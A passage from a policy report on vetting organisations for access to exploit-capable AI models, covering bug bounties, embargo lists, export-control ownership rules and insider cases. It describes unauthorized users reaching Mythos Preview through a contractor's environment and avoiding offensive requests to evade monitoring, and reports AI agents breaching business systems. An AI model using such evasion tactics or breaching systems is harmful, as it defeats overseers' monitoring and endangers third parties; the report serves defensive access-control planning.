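A partner that depends on a model should plan for losing access without warning. In June, Anthropic's deadline was just before seven on a Friday evening. Suppose a foreign utility had used Mythos 5 to find 40 possible flaws in its control software and had confirmed 12 by then. If its notes and test code existed only in an online workspace tied to the model, it might have known it was vulnerable but been unable to look up where. Partners should keep their own secure copies of their findings, even though each copy adds to the risk of a leak.

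If the developer itself gets only 90 minutes' notice, it can't give partners much warning, but it can promise to tell them immediately what an order covers, which models still work, and what will happen to jobs already running. Spencer Fane suggests that customers also ask a developer to disclose any pending or threatened export order when they sign the contract, and to notify them promptly if one comes later. These terms would have been useful in June, because neither the order nor its reversal gave customers any right to notice.

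The partner also needs a fallback model. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, and Anthropic's tests suggest it could have continued much of the routine search for flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every internal tool that calls a restricted model, check that their data rules and promises to customers allow a switch, and prepare to reroute the tool. Partners should test the switch in advance, because a tool built around one model may work badly with another.

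Using a second American developer as a backup only partly protects a foreign partner from losing access. On 26 June a foreign company had no access to Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 was available only to a small group. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch". A less capable model running on the partner's own machines would be a more dependable backup, because no developer can turn it off remotely.

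Screening users by nationality would mainly have helped American partners. If Anthropic had known which users were US citizens or lawful residents, it could have cut off only the others. It could hardly have checked every Fable 5 user in time, but a vetted programme has far fewer users. Anthropic's Red Team tier, for example, now allows at most 75 users per organization. A developer could therefore record each user's citizenship and residence status at enrolment and use the information only if the law requires it.

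The developer should also record where each partner is incorporated and which company employs each user, because the letter of 26 June exempted foreign employees of listed organizations. With both sets of records, the developer could have followed either June letter without shutting out people the government allowed. Neither set would have preserved a foreign partner's access on 12 June. The copies of its findings and a fallback it had already tested would have helped that partner more.

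## What do bug bounties and embargo lists show about vetting?

Software makers trusted outsiders with vulnerabilities long before AI models could find them. Many offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Some open-source projects also run embargo lists, through which they tell chosen organizations about a flaw before the public, as Microsoft does for its own products through MAPP. A dishonest member of an embargo list can leak flaws that others found, whereas a bounty hunter can leak only their own findings. A partner with a strong AI model is closer to the bounty hunter, but it can find far more flaws.

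### From open bounties to closed pools

HackerOne, an American company that runs bug bounties for other organizations, lets everyone on its platform test the systems in its public programmes. Most of these systems are on the open internet, so criminals can probe them without joining the platform.

Researchers join private bug bounty programmes by invitation. HackerOne's *Invitations* lists the criteria as an established reputation, no conduct violations, and a "signal" score that isn't negative, where signal measures the average quality of a person's reports. Some programmes also require an identity check, and researchers lose access if they don't renew it every 12 months, according to Cyber Security News.

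The most sensitive programmes use a pool called H1 Clear. HackerOne admits only adults who have a signal of at least 4, a score of at least 15 for the severity of their findings, and $15,000 in lifetime bounties. They must also pass a criminal background check. HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement* has them consent to checks of court records, government sanctions and professional references. Customers can narrow the pool further by residence or citizenship.

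It makes sense to look at past work before paying for a background check, because a criminal record check finds only people a court has already convicted. First-time thieves and most intelligence officers would pass it.

The background check also makes vetting depend indirectly on the researcher's country. HackerOne excludes people from countries that don't permit such checks, however good their record on the platform. Elsewhere it runs the fullest check that local law allows, so a pass in one country can show much less about a researcher than a pass in another.

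Synack, another American company, vets all researchers before giving them paid work. It believes that public bounties could encourage unethical hacking or give cover for it. Synack reviews an applicant's résumé, tests their skills, checks their identity and background, interviews them, and trains them. Synack's *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* reports that the company has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Synack still routes all testing by accepted researchers through its own network connection, records the traffic, and can stop a test at the push of a button.

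Synack also refuses anyone living in a place under US sanctions or trade restrictions, and gives China and Russia as examples. A Chinese citizen in Toronto could therefore apply, but a Canadian in Shanghai couldn't. For public-sector work, Synack looks at citizenship instead and takes only Americans, Canadians, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders, so the Chinese citizen in Toronto would be ineligible.

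The public-sector pool gives priority to people who have served in US military cyber units, and many members still work for the government. Their ties to a state that carries out cyberattacks count in their favour because that state is the customer. A German utility choosing testers might reasonably see the same ties as a risk.

The US government vets outside hackers for some of its systems but not for others. In September 2020, its civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered other civilian agencies to publish a policy for outsiders who find flaws in their internet-facing systems (CISA, 2020). HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01* explains that agencies can't demand personal information from people who report flaws, or restrict testing to vetted people or US citizens. The Defense Department was stricter with its challenges on HackerOne, which were open only to background-checked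 hackers in an "acceptable region", according to an older copy of HackerOne's *Background Checks*.

These rules are broadly consistent, because vetting is more useful when admission gives people something they couldn't otherwise get. Anyone can already attack a public website, so vetting bug bounty participants would mostly turn away honest people. The same reasoning supports the stricter checks that OpenAI and Anthropic make before letting people use their models to write exploits.

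The VIP programme at GitHub, the code-hosting service, is probably the closest that bug bounties come to early access. GitHub (2023) invites researchers who have earned at least $20,000 from its bounty and sent at least two reports in the last two years, and gives them more access to features still in testing. It already knows how these researchers behave when they find a flaw in its software, which is better evidence than a certificate.

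### Sanctions and the 2022 payment freeze

Sanctions are a separate obstacle, because an American platform generally can't pay a person under US sanctions even if it trusts them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, HackerOne paused payments to researchers in Russia and Belarus. The freeze also hit Ukrainians, and HackerOne later apologized to them, according to The Stack (2022).

Withholding a bounty does little for security, since the researcher has already handed over the flaw, and it may push the researcher to sell the next one to a less scrupulous buyer. HackerOne may have been legally required to withhold some of the payments, but the Ukrainian cases show how easily a rule based on location can penalize the wrong people. Synack's list names Crimea separately, so a screener who checks only the country can't apply it properly.

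A developer has to run the same legal check. A refusal because of sanctions is not a judgement of the applicant's trustworthiness, so it should not count against them if the sanctions later end.

### The HackerOne employee who resold reports

Bounty platforms put most of their vetting effort into outsiders, but in 2022 a HackerOne employee used some of the reports submitted to the platform to claim bounties for flaws that other people had found. The employee assessed incoming reports for several customers and had access to them from 4 April to 23 June. The employee claimed the bounties through a fake account and was paid in a handful of cases, according to The Hacker News (2022).

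On 22 June a customer told HackerOne about a suspicious message from someone calling themselves "rzlr". The message described a flaw the customer already knew about. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne used its access logs to identify one of its employees as the likely culprit within 11 hours, and cut off the employee's access within a day. It found seven customers whom the employee had contacted. A Twitter account with the same name complained about "baseless claims" by HackerOne, though it isn't clear that the complaint was about this case.

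HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice rejected the criticism that too many staff could see the reports, saying this employee needed them to do the job. If he was right, tighter permissions wouldn't have prevented the theft. The logs made the case easy to solve, but only after the customer had noticed something suspicious. The employee had to contact the victims to get paid. Someone selling the same reports to an intelligence service would have had no reason to contact them, and might have gone undetected for much longer than 11 weeks.

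Partners that serve customers create a similar weak point for AI developers. A security company that runs Mythos for 40 hospitals has staff who can see the software flaws of all 40. Vetting the hospitals would not protect against a dishonest employee at the security company.

### Two embargo lists

The security project Openwall runs the linux-distros list, which is used to warn the makers of Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system, such as Debian and Ubuntu). The Xen Project has its own list for Xen, software that lets one physical server run separate virtual machines for many customers. A flaw in Xen can let one cloud customer attack another.

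The table compares the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* with those in Xen Project's *Security policy*, which Xen last revised in January 2026.

| | linux-distros | Xen |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Makers of Unix-like systems with users outside their own organization | Public hosting companies; sellers and distributors of Xen-based systems; organizations with about 300,000 virtual machines on Xen |
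| What they must show | At least a year of publicly releasing security fixes within 10 days; someone trusted to vouch for them; willingness to share the list's work | Public web pages that prove their service, their use of Xen, and how outsiders can report flaws to them |
| What they may do before publication | Prepare fixes; protect their own most essential systems only in rare, extreme cases | Prepare fixes and, usually, install them on live systems |
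| Length of the embargo | At most 14 days, preferably under 7 | Usually two working weeks after members hear |
| If a member leaks | It must tell the list and the reporter at once, investigate, and report what it will change | No procedure or penalty in the policy |

Both lists choose members mainly by whether they can make good use of a warning. Openwall's reason for its 10-day rule is that a week's notice won't much help users of a distribution that takes a long time to release a fix. Members can share a flaw only with colleagues who need to know about it to work on the fix.

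Xen applied the same idea to a government. In 2021 ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, asked to join Xen's predisclosure list so that it could alert others. Xen Project's *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list* (2021) shows that the security team turned it down because organizations that monitor and warn others weren't in any of the listed categories. The team had no discretion to make an exception, but suggested that some of the organizations ANSSI serves might qualify on their own.

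The decision was somewhat rigid, since a national agency could have helped French hosting companies prepare. But ANSSI received a reason and an alternative, and anyone could read the exchange. Applicants to Xen's list can also appeal through the project's governance process. By comparison, OpenAI's support staff can't explain a refusal to the person refused.

Neither list has a rule about nationality. The members of linux-distros include the Russian distribution ALT Linux, and Xen's include the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360. If Huawei sells a product in China that contains Xen, China's two-day reporting rule means that its industry ministry could learn of a flaw 12 days before the public. Xen doesn't ask applicants whether they have such reporting duties. That is a gap in otherwise careful rules, though it isn't evidence that a Chinese member has ever leaked.

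An intelligence service could also easily meet Xen's criteria by setting up a small hosting company with real prices and a few real customers. The linux-distros list makes this harder by requiring an existing member or long-standing participant to vouch for at least one of the applicant's people, but this rule favours people who already have friends in the community.

### Did the lists favour large cloud companies?

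Xen's first rules, published in 2011, set "large scale" at 300,000 virtual machines for hosting companies too, a threshold that suited companies like Amazon. But Xen promised to consider other well-established organizations case by case (Xen Project, 2011).

Xen Project's *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, a mailing-list debate that followed a flaw in 2012, discussed whether big users should be on the embargo list and install fixes before the embargo ended. A good argument for including them is that one large cloud company can protect a huge number of customers while adding only one organization that could leak. But a small host's customers are just as exposed, and they may well move to a bigger rival if it always patches first. One participant suggested a list open to anyone with a website, a matching company email address and a scan of an official document, but admitted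 that it would be less secure.

Another worry was the members' power over timing. Matt Wilson, an engineer at Amazon, argued against letting the members set publication dates as a committee. Under the present rules, Xen's security team controls any change to the date once members know about the flaw, so that members can't pressure the person who found it.

In 2013 Xen opened its embargo list to hosting companies of any size that offer a genuine service to the public. Many apparently didn't think of applying until the autumn of 2014, when Amazon, Rackspace and IBM's SoftLayer had to reboot their public clouds to fix one flaw, as eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure* recounts. Xen's membership log shows 24 organizations joining between 26 and 30 September, in the last days before Xen published the flaw, including SoftLayer on the 29th and Alibaba on the 30th.

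The others had presumably learned from news of the reboots that they were missing early notice of a flaw. Any attacker could also have learned from that news when to apply. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) reports that the team had to formalize its tracking of applications hastily during the embargo. Afterwards Xen Project moved applications to a public mailing list and rewrote the criteria so that outsiders could check them. Another simple precaution would be to tell new members only about flaws reported after they join.

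A similar dispute arose over the linux-distros list in April 2014. Qlustar, a small distribution, had failed to get in, and when Amazon's distribution applied, someone from Qlustar asked on the oss-sec mailing list for either an explanation or clear criteria. Openwall posted detailed criteria in June 2017. Amazon is a member today and Qlustar isn't. That may be fair, but nobody could judge whether it was while the criteria were vague.

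### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known dispute over who should be told about a flaw first concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the processors of most modern computers. They let a program read memory that should be off limits, including other people's passwords. Google's researchers told the chip makers in June 2017. Intel planned to go public on 9 January 2018, but the news broke early and the companies had to disclose the flaws on 3 January.

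Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers about the CPU bugs, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) summarizes the report and the replies. Intel said it had meant to brief the government before the planned disclosure date. Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement, and Alibaba called the idea it had shared the information with Beijing "speculative and baseless". Jake Williams, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, said it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew, because the Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications.

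Small cloud companies had been left out too. Microsoft, Google and Amazon protected their customers before the news came out, while Joyent, a smaller American provider, had to start from nothing. Its technology chief complained that the others had had a six-month head start.

At a Senate committee hearing on 11 July 2018, the chairman, John Thune, said the committee had confirmed that Huawei also knew about Spectre and Meltdown before the public did, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. MeriTalk (2018) quotes him as saying that of the companies the committee had asked, only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January. None had asked CERT/CC for help. Intel declined to testify.

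It is well established that at least one Chinese company knew about the flaws before most of the US government did. Nobody at the hearing produced evidence that Huawei, Lenovo or Alibaba had passed the information on. OODA Loop (2018), summarizing a news report, wrote that the companies "likely" had. That is plausible, but it rests on general beliefs about Chinese companies. The case also happened four years before China's vulnerability regulation, so that regulation did not yet require the companies to report the flaws.

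There was an ordinary technical reason to tell some foreign companies early. Within 10 days, the chip designer Arm notified the partners that design their own processors from its architecture, because only they could work out whether their chips were affected (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*). Arm waited until January to tell partners that use its finished designs, since they didn't need to develop fixes. Huawei designs Arm-based chips, so it may have been in the early group. Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary".

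The US government couldn't fix the processors, but it could have prepared to protect its own computers and advise others. Art Manion of CERT/CC made roughly this argument to the senators in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018). He would first tell the companies that can fix a flaw, then those that build on their products, and in rare cases the big service providers and infrastructure defenders. He thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and should have told more people sooner, with a shorter embargo.

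Manion's figures are some of the best evidence on how often embargoes fail. He knew of only a few leaks by organizations that CERT/CC had told privately, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He could count only the leaks that came to light, and most of the flaws in those cases were probably of little interest to spies. A secret as big as Meltdown was harder to keep, and hints of it began to appear in public in November 2017.

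He also asked which governments to tell. One option was to tell those that a company trusts to keep the embargo and use the information only for defence. The United States wouldn't clearly pass that test, because it keeps some vulnerabilities for its own attacks. Microsoft had a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice of vulnerabilities, but Meltdown and Spectre came out six days early, so that notice would have arrived too late.

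After the criticism at the hearing, companies had good reason to tell the US government about vulnerabilities earlier, and some had already begun to do so. Arm briefed the Department of Homeland Security on a later variant of Spectre before it became public.

### What carries over to AI models

A bounty hunter's record is good evidence of how they will behave in similar work with similar stakes. Synack typically pays between $500 and several thousand dollars for a vulnerability. Someone who has honestly reported 30 such vulnerabilities may behave differently with an exploit that a government would buy for a hundred times as much.

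Bug bounty platforms also grant narrower access. A platform approves a researcher for one target at a time, and the approval doesn't help the researcher attack anything else. A partner whose model writes exploits can use it on any software the partner can obtain. The partner is also an organization, so its good record may be the work of a few engineers who later leave. GitHub's method still seems worth copying in a modified form. A developer could first have a new partner use the model on the partner's own code, see how quickly and discreetly the partner fixes what it finds, and only then consider letting it use the model to write exploits. A small foreign company without a record could build one this way.

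The need to act is the easiest rule to borrow from the embargo lists. A developer could ask every applicant which software it would fix with the model and who would write the patches. A hospital group that maintains its own records system has a good answer, while a ministry that wants to "monitor threats" has a weaker one and might do just as well with finished advice from others. The question applies equally in every country, but a good answer doesn't remove the risk that a government will demand the findings.

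Public criteria are also worth copying. An AI developer could publish its requirements and tell each refused applicant which one it failed, even if it can't copy the public applications. A bank, for example, may not want to announce that it is looking for flaws in its payment system.

Of the embargo lists' practices, short embargoes transfer least well to model access. A list member learns of one flaw and must keep it secret for two weeks at most, while a partner may use a model for a year and find new flaws every day. The model's developer could set a time limit for each flaw, but that would depend on maintainers fixing the flaws in time. Embargoes on the existing lists already run close to the limit. Openwall recorded one of 11.7 days for a flaw in the cloud software OpenStack in February 2026 and one of just over 14 days for a set of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security feature.

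AI has also led some maintainers to doubt whether embargoes are still worthwhile. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on Openwall's public list that he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Coopersmith replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that other maintainers receiving similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree. If they are right, an AI developer should worry mainly about leaks of the flaws that only its restricted model can find.

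The Linux kernel's security team avoids choosing whom to trust by giving nobody advance notice of flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of the team, wrote in May that otherwise "we will have to tell everyone about everything", as quoted in Hacker News' *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*. He said this was the only policy that the legal and governmental agencies had all accepted. The policy is fair to every country, but distributions have to find out for themselves which of the kernel's many fixes are urgent, unless the person who reported the flaw warns them.

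## What should be checked about an organisation itself?

An applicant's country is only part of what an AI developer should consider before granting early access. The developer also needs to know who owns the organization, who else it works for, and who will actually use the account.

US export officials already ask foreign companies similar questions before approving them to receive controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires every name the company trades under, a physical address (a post office box isn't enough), and an account of its owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures and ties to government or military organizations. Data centre operators must also describe their security, explain how they control employees' access and, unless the law forbids it, name their customers. An AI developer could use most of these questions with little change.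 The main gap is that officials don't ask how a company handles vulnerabilities.

### Eight checks, in order

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, several of which also provide the names needed for the next check. A developer needs the organisation's exact legal name to look up its owners, and needs the owners' names to check them against a sanctions list.

| Check | Evidence | Source | How it can fail |
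|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal identity | Registration number, trading names, physical address | National company register; a call to a number the applicant didn't supply | A properly registered front company passes |
| 2. Ultimate owners | Chart of owners, up to named people or a state | Share registers, audited accounts, a signed statement | The real owner uses a nominee |
| 3. Sanctions and export lists | Any match for the applicant, its owners or its directors | US Treasury and Commerce Department lists; lists in the applicant's own country | A name from another alphabet has several spellings |
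| 4. Government and offensive work | Customers for exploits, surveillance tools or undisclosed flaws | Applicant's statement, procurement records, published supplier lists | Secret contracts appear in none of these |
| 5. Account holders | Each user's name, employer, role and residence | Identity check; confirmation from the employer | A trusted user sells what they find |
| 6. Subcontractors | Outside companies whose staff or software can reach the account or the findings | Supplier contracts, login records | The contractor has contractors of its own |
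| 7. Internal security | Where findings are stored, who can read them, what the logs record | Independent audit or test report | The audit covered a different part of the company |
| 8. Disclosure record | Dates of report, fix and publication for recent serious flaws | Public advisories; software makers that have received its reports | A quiet leak leaves no trace, and good engineers leave |

The applicant supplies a lot of this evidence itself, so the developer should get at least some of it from other people. The phone call in the first row helps because someone posing as a real hospital can copy its registration number from a public register, but can't easily answer the hospital's switchboard.

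For the fourth check, the developer needs to know whether the applicant sells exploits or unreported flaws, and to whom. Having a government as a customer isn't a problem in itself, since a company that patches a ministry's email servers is a defender. In China, part of the answer is in the published list of companies that supply the intelligence service's database. Elsewhere such contracts are usually secret, and an honest applicant may not be allowed to mention them. The developer can still ask whether the people who will use the model also do that kind of work.

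### How much ownership counts?

US rules use two ownership thresholds. License Exception ACE treats a utility or telecoms company as part of the government if the state owns at least 25% of it. The Treasury Department blocks dealings with the people and companies on its sanctions list, and with any entity they own at least 50% of. International Trade Insights (2025) explains that indirect stakes count, and that the stakes of several sanctioned owners are added together. An American developer generally can't do business with a blocked company, so the 50% rule matters even if access to a hosted model isn't an export.

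In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the same approach to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters need a licence to supply, and to its list of military end users. The change, known as the Affiliates Rule, applied the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed organizations, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). It took effect immediately, but the White House agreed to suspend it about a month later, after trade talks with China.

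The rule is still suspended. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027. Unless the government acts again, a foreign subsidiary that needs no licence today could need one on 11 January, even if nothing about it has changed. A developer should do the calculation now and keep the result.

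### A firm behind two layers of companies

Suppose a telecoms company in Taiwan applies. A holding company owns 60% of it, and its staff own the other 40%. A manufacturer on the Entity List owns 50% of the holding company, a Taiwanese state investment fund owns 45%, and the founder owns 5%.

The Affiliates Rule applies to each layer of ownership separately. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes it, a company is restricted if an owner with a stake of at least 50% is itself restricted, even if that owner is restricted only because of who owns it and isn't on the list. The manufacturer owns half of the holding company, so the holding company is restricted. The holding company owns 60% of the applicant, so the applicant is restricted too. Multiplying the two stakes gives 30%, which would wrongly suggest that the applicant is clear.

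| Test | Calculation | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | 50% of the holding company, then 60% of the applicant | No restriction during the suspension; restricted if the rule returns |
| Treasury sanctions, if the manufacturer were on that list instead | The same | Blocked now |
| 25% state ownership under ACE | 45% × 60% = 27% | Probably a government end user |

The last result is less certain because the fund could argue that a minority owner of the holding company controls none of the holding company's votes. If it lost that argument, an exporter would probably need a licence to sell the company an attack tool.

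If the manufacturer sells one share to the founder, its stake falls just below 50% and the Affiliates Rule no longer covers the holding company or the applicant, although the manufacturer has lost almost no influence. If the founder then sells their whole stake to a second listed company, the two listed owners together hold over half and the restriction applies again.

A developer often won't know the exact ownership percentages. The suspended rule addresses this with a warning sign called Red Flag 29, which requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a listed organization is among the owners but can't find out how much it holds. A developer could similarly put an application on hold until it has the figure, so that applicants don't benefit from hiding their owners.

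The thresholds also miss connections to companies that aren't among the applicant's owners, such as i-Soon, a hack-for-hire company in which the parent of MAPP member Legendsec held a stake. To find such a connection, the developer has to identify the applicant's parent and then check what else it owns.

### The manager who sold exploits to Russia

Peter Williams would have looked like an excellent account holder. He is an Australian who worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. He then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, an exploit-development unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, and became Trenchant's general manager.

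From about 2022 to 2025, Williams used his access to his employer's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. His written contracts with the broker promised him further payments for follow-on support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

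He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted costing his employer $35 million. A federal judge in Washington sentenced him on 24 February 2026 to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The department didn't name the employer, but CyberScoop identifies it as Trenchant and reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker.

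Williams admitted the theft. Prosecutors said hackers had likely used the exploits against numerous victims, but the department did not identify any in its announcements.

Both the employer and the employee would have passed a rule based on country, and a criminal record check would presumably have found nothing. Williams reportedly made $1.3 million from the thefts, about $160,000 for each component, and few employers can be sure that none of their staff would steal for that much.

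If an AI developer's partner has permission to develop exploits, a dishonest manager there could ask the model for new ones instead of stealing existing ones from a secure network. The manager would be easier to catch than Williams in one respect, because the developer can monitor a hosted model, whereas Trenchant's tools were on its own network, where Williams was in charge. When a developer checks the list of account holders, it should ask why each person needs an account. A general manager usually doesn't run the scans and shouldn't get an account just because of their rank.

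### The contractor's way into Mythos

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on 7 April without having to pass Anthropic's partner selection. They came in through the working environment of an outside company that evaluates Anthropic's models, where one of the outsiders was employed. They also had information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

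The evidence that the group had access is good. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) appeared on 21 April. The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, monitoring only for suspicious security requests would have missed it. Regularly comparing the people logging in with a list of those who should have accounts would have been more likely to catch the group, but only if it had used a login of its own, because someone using a contractor's login looks like the contractor.

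*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, who thought such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access at the partner companies. This is persuasive even if the number is a guess, because a developer that approves 50 organizations is trusting everyone those organizations give a login. Lindner also concludes that China must have got in, but this is speculation, because the incident shows that getting in was fairly easy, not who else did it.

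The contractor in this incident was Anthropic's own, so checking the partners more carefully would not have prevented it, but many partners also let contractors into their systems. A developer should ask an applicant which outside companies, including software suppliers, could reach the account or the findings, and apply the fifth check to their staff too. In October, AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). If a company with Anthropic's resources can have such a weakness, a regional water utility surely can, so the developer should ask for a recent test of the systems that would hold the findings.

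### Approving named companies in advance

The US government has long approved particular companies in countries it is wary of. Its Validated End-User programme, which began in 2007, covered companies in China and India. American exporters could ship agreed items to an approved company without a separate licence each time.

Either the foreign company or its American supplier could apply for validated end-user status. The Bureau of Industry and Security invited companies to send in a draft for comments first, according to its *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, last updated in 2017. Someone with authority to bind the foreign company had to sign a statement promising that it would use the items only for permitted civilian purposes, keep records, and let US officials inspect the site.

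A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides within 30 days of receiving a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to admit a company but only a majority to remove one. A refused company with new information can ask the committee to reconsider. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company that fails this stricter test can still apply for ordinary licences.

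Requiring unanimous approval protects against bad admissions, but it can cause many wrongful refusals. If four reviewers each independently objected to 10% of sound applicants, about 34% of sound applicants would be refused. A developer that gives a veto each to its lawyers, security staff, sales staff and government contacts should expect a similar effect.

Approval also covers only listed items at listed addresses, so a company can't move a machine to another of its own factories unless that factory has approval too. An approved company often has to send regular reports, and it must tell the government about material changes. Officials review records periodically and can visit. Approval has no expiry date, but the government can withdraw it at any time.

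An AI developer could make its approvals similarly narrow by approving a named team for a stated purpose instead of a whole company. A change of owner would then lead to a new review, which matters because the checks in the table can become out of date.

The programme's recent history is less encouraging for partners. In 2023 the US government expanded the approvals of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix so that their Chinese factories could keep receiving American equipment. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that it had coordinated the change with Seoul to protect chip supplies.

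Two years later, under a new administration, the bureau called this arrangement a loophole and ended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew authorization from Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese units and from a former Intel plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought. The bureau estimated that the change would add 1,000 licence applications a year. Fortune (2025) reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its Nanjing factory.

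The Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that foreign-owned factories had a privilege that American-owned ones lacked. The bureau didn't accuse any of these companies of misusing equipment, so they could have passed every inspection and still lost their status.

The chipmakers had 120 days to apply for licences, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to cut off its foreign users in June 2026. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix all received annual licences for 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China*. The bureau had said it wouldn't license upgrades, but Kommersant (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Samsung confirmed in October that it was modernizing its Chinese plant in close contact with Washington. Officials may have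 relaxed their position, or Samsung may be using equipment they were willing to license.

### What small organizations can prove

According to the bureau's FAQs, companies with existing export compliance systems will find it easiest to qualify. AI developers' programmes have the same bias. A large bank has an ownership chart, an auditor and a staff directory, while an open-source project may have two maintainers in different countries and no legal entity.

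Those maintainers can still pass several checks at almost no cost and without a compliance department. They can show they control the project by publishing a short agreed text in its repository or signing a message with the key they use for releases. Their years of public changes and security advisories show how they handle flaws, often in more detail than a company would reveal. They can also pass an identity check as individuals, log in with a physical security key, and keep the findings on one encrypted machine.

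A small water utility can show its operating licence, the contract with the supplier that maintains its control software, and the names of the two or three people who would use the model. It probably can't show a mature security team. If it can't say who would fix the flaws the model finds, a managed service would probably suit it better than direct access.

If the applicant can't prove something, the developer could ask someone who has worked with the applicant to vouch for it, as the linux-distros list does. For a maintainer, that could be the foundation that hosts the project or a distribution that ships its code. For a utility, it could be the regulator or the national incident-response team. A specific reference, such as "we have sent this maintainer four unpublished flaws since 2022, and none became public early", is far more useful than a general statement of good character.

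Those who vouch for an organisation may have their own interests. A supplier may want the sale, and a national team may answer to a government that also runs hackers. They can also be wrong about someone they know well. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had added it after doing useful work on the project for more than two years and becoming a maintainer. Before the discovery, he would have had a good public record and probably a good reference.

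Having new partners use the model only on their own code at first would limit the damage a dishonest maintainer could do. He can already plant flaws in that code, so a model that finds more of them adds fairly little to what he can do.

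## What conditions should come with access?

Vetting always leaves some doubt about a partner, but a developer can accept more doubt if its terms of use limit the harm a bad partner could do. Suppose a foreign payments company seems honest, but the developer can't rule out that one of its engineers would sell the flaws the model finds. If the company can scan only its own payment software, the engineer would mostly be limited to selling flaws in that software, whereas an unrestricted account would let him look for flaws in Windows too.

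### Limits on users, code and volume

Hosted access makes the other conditions enforceable. A partner with its own copy of the weights could ignore them, so a developer shouldn't give the weights to a partner it has doubts about.

Access should also be limited to a list of named users. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, a partner can add only members of the team named in its application. Every administrator counts towards the user limit, presumably because administrators could give themselves access.

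Approving a list of users does little if anyone who gets hold of their logins can use them. An API key, for example, is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, and a thief can use it as easily as its owner. Anthropic's higher tiers don't allow these keys. Its Defense tier accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will accept none. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires organizations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. Employees then log in through their employer's system, so someone who leaves the company can lose access to the model along with their email.

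Limiting a partner to its own code is harder. Both developers require permission to test a system, but Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, and that covers a lot of other people's software. A developer could disallow bug bounty research for a partner it is unsure of.

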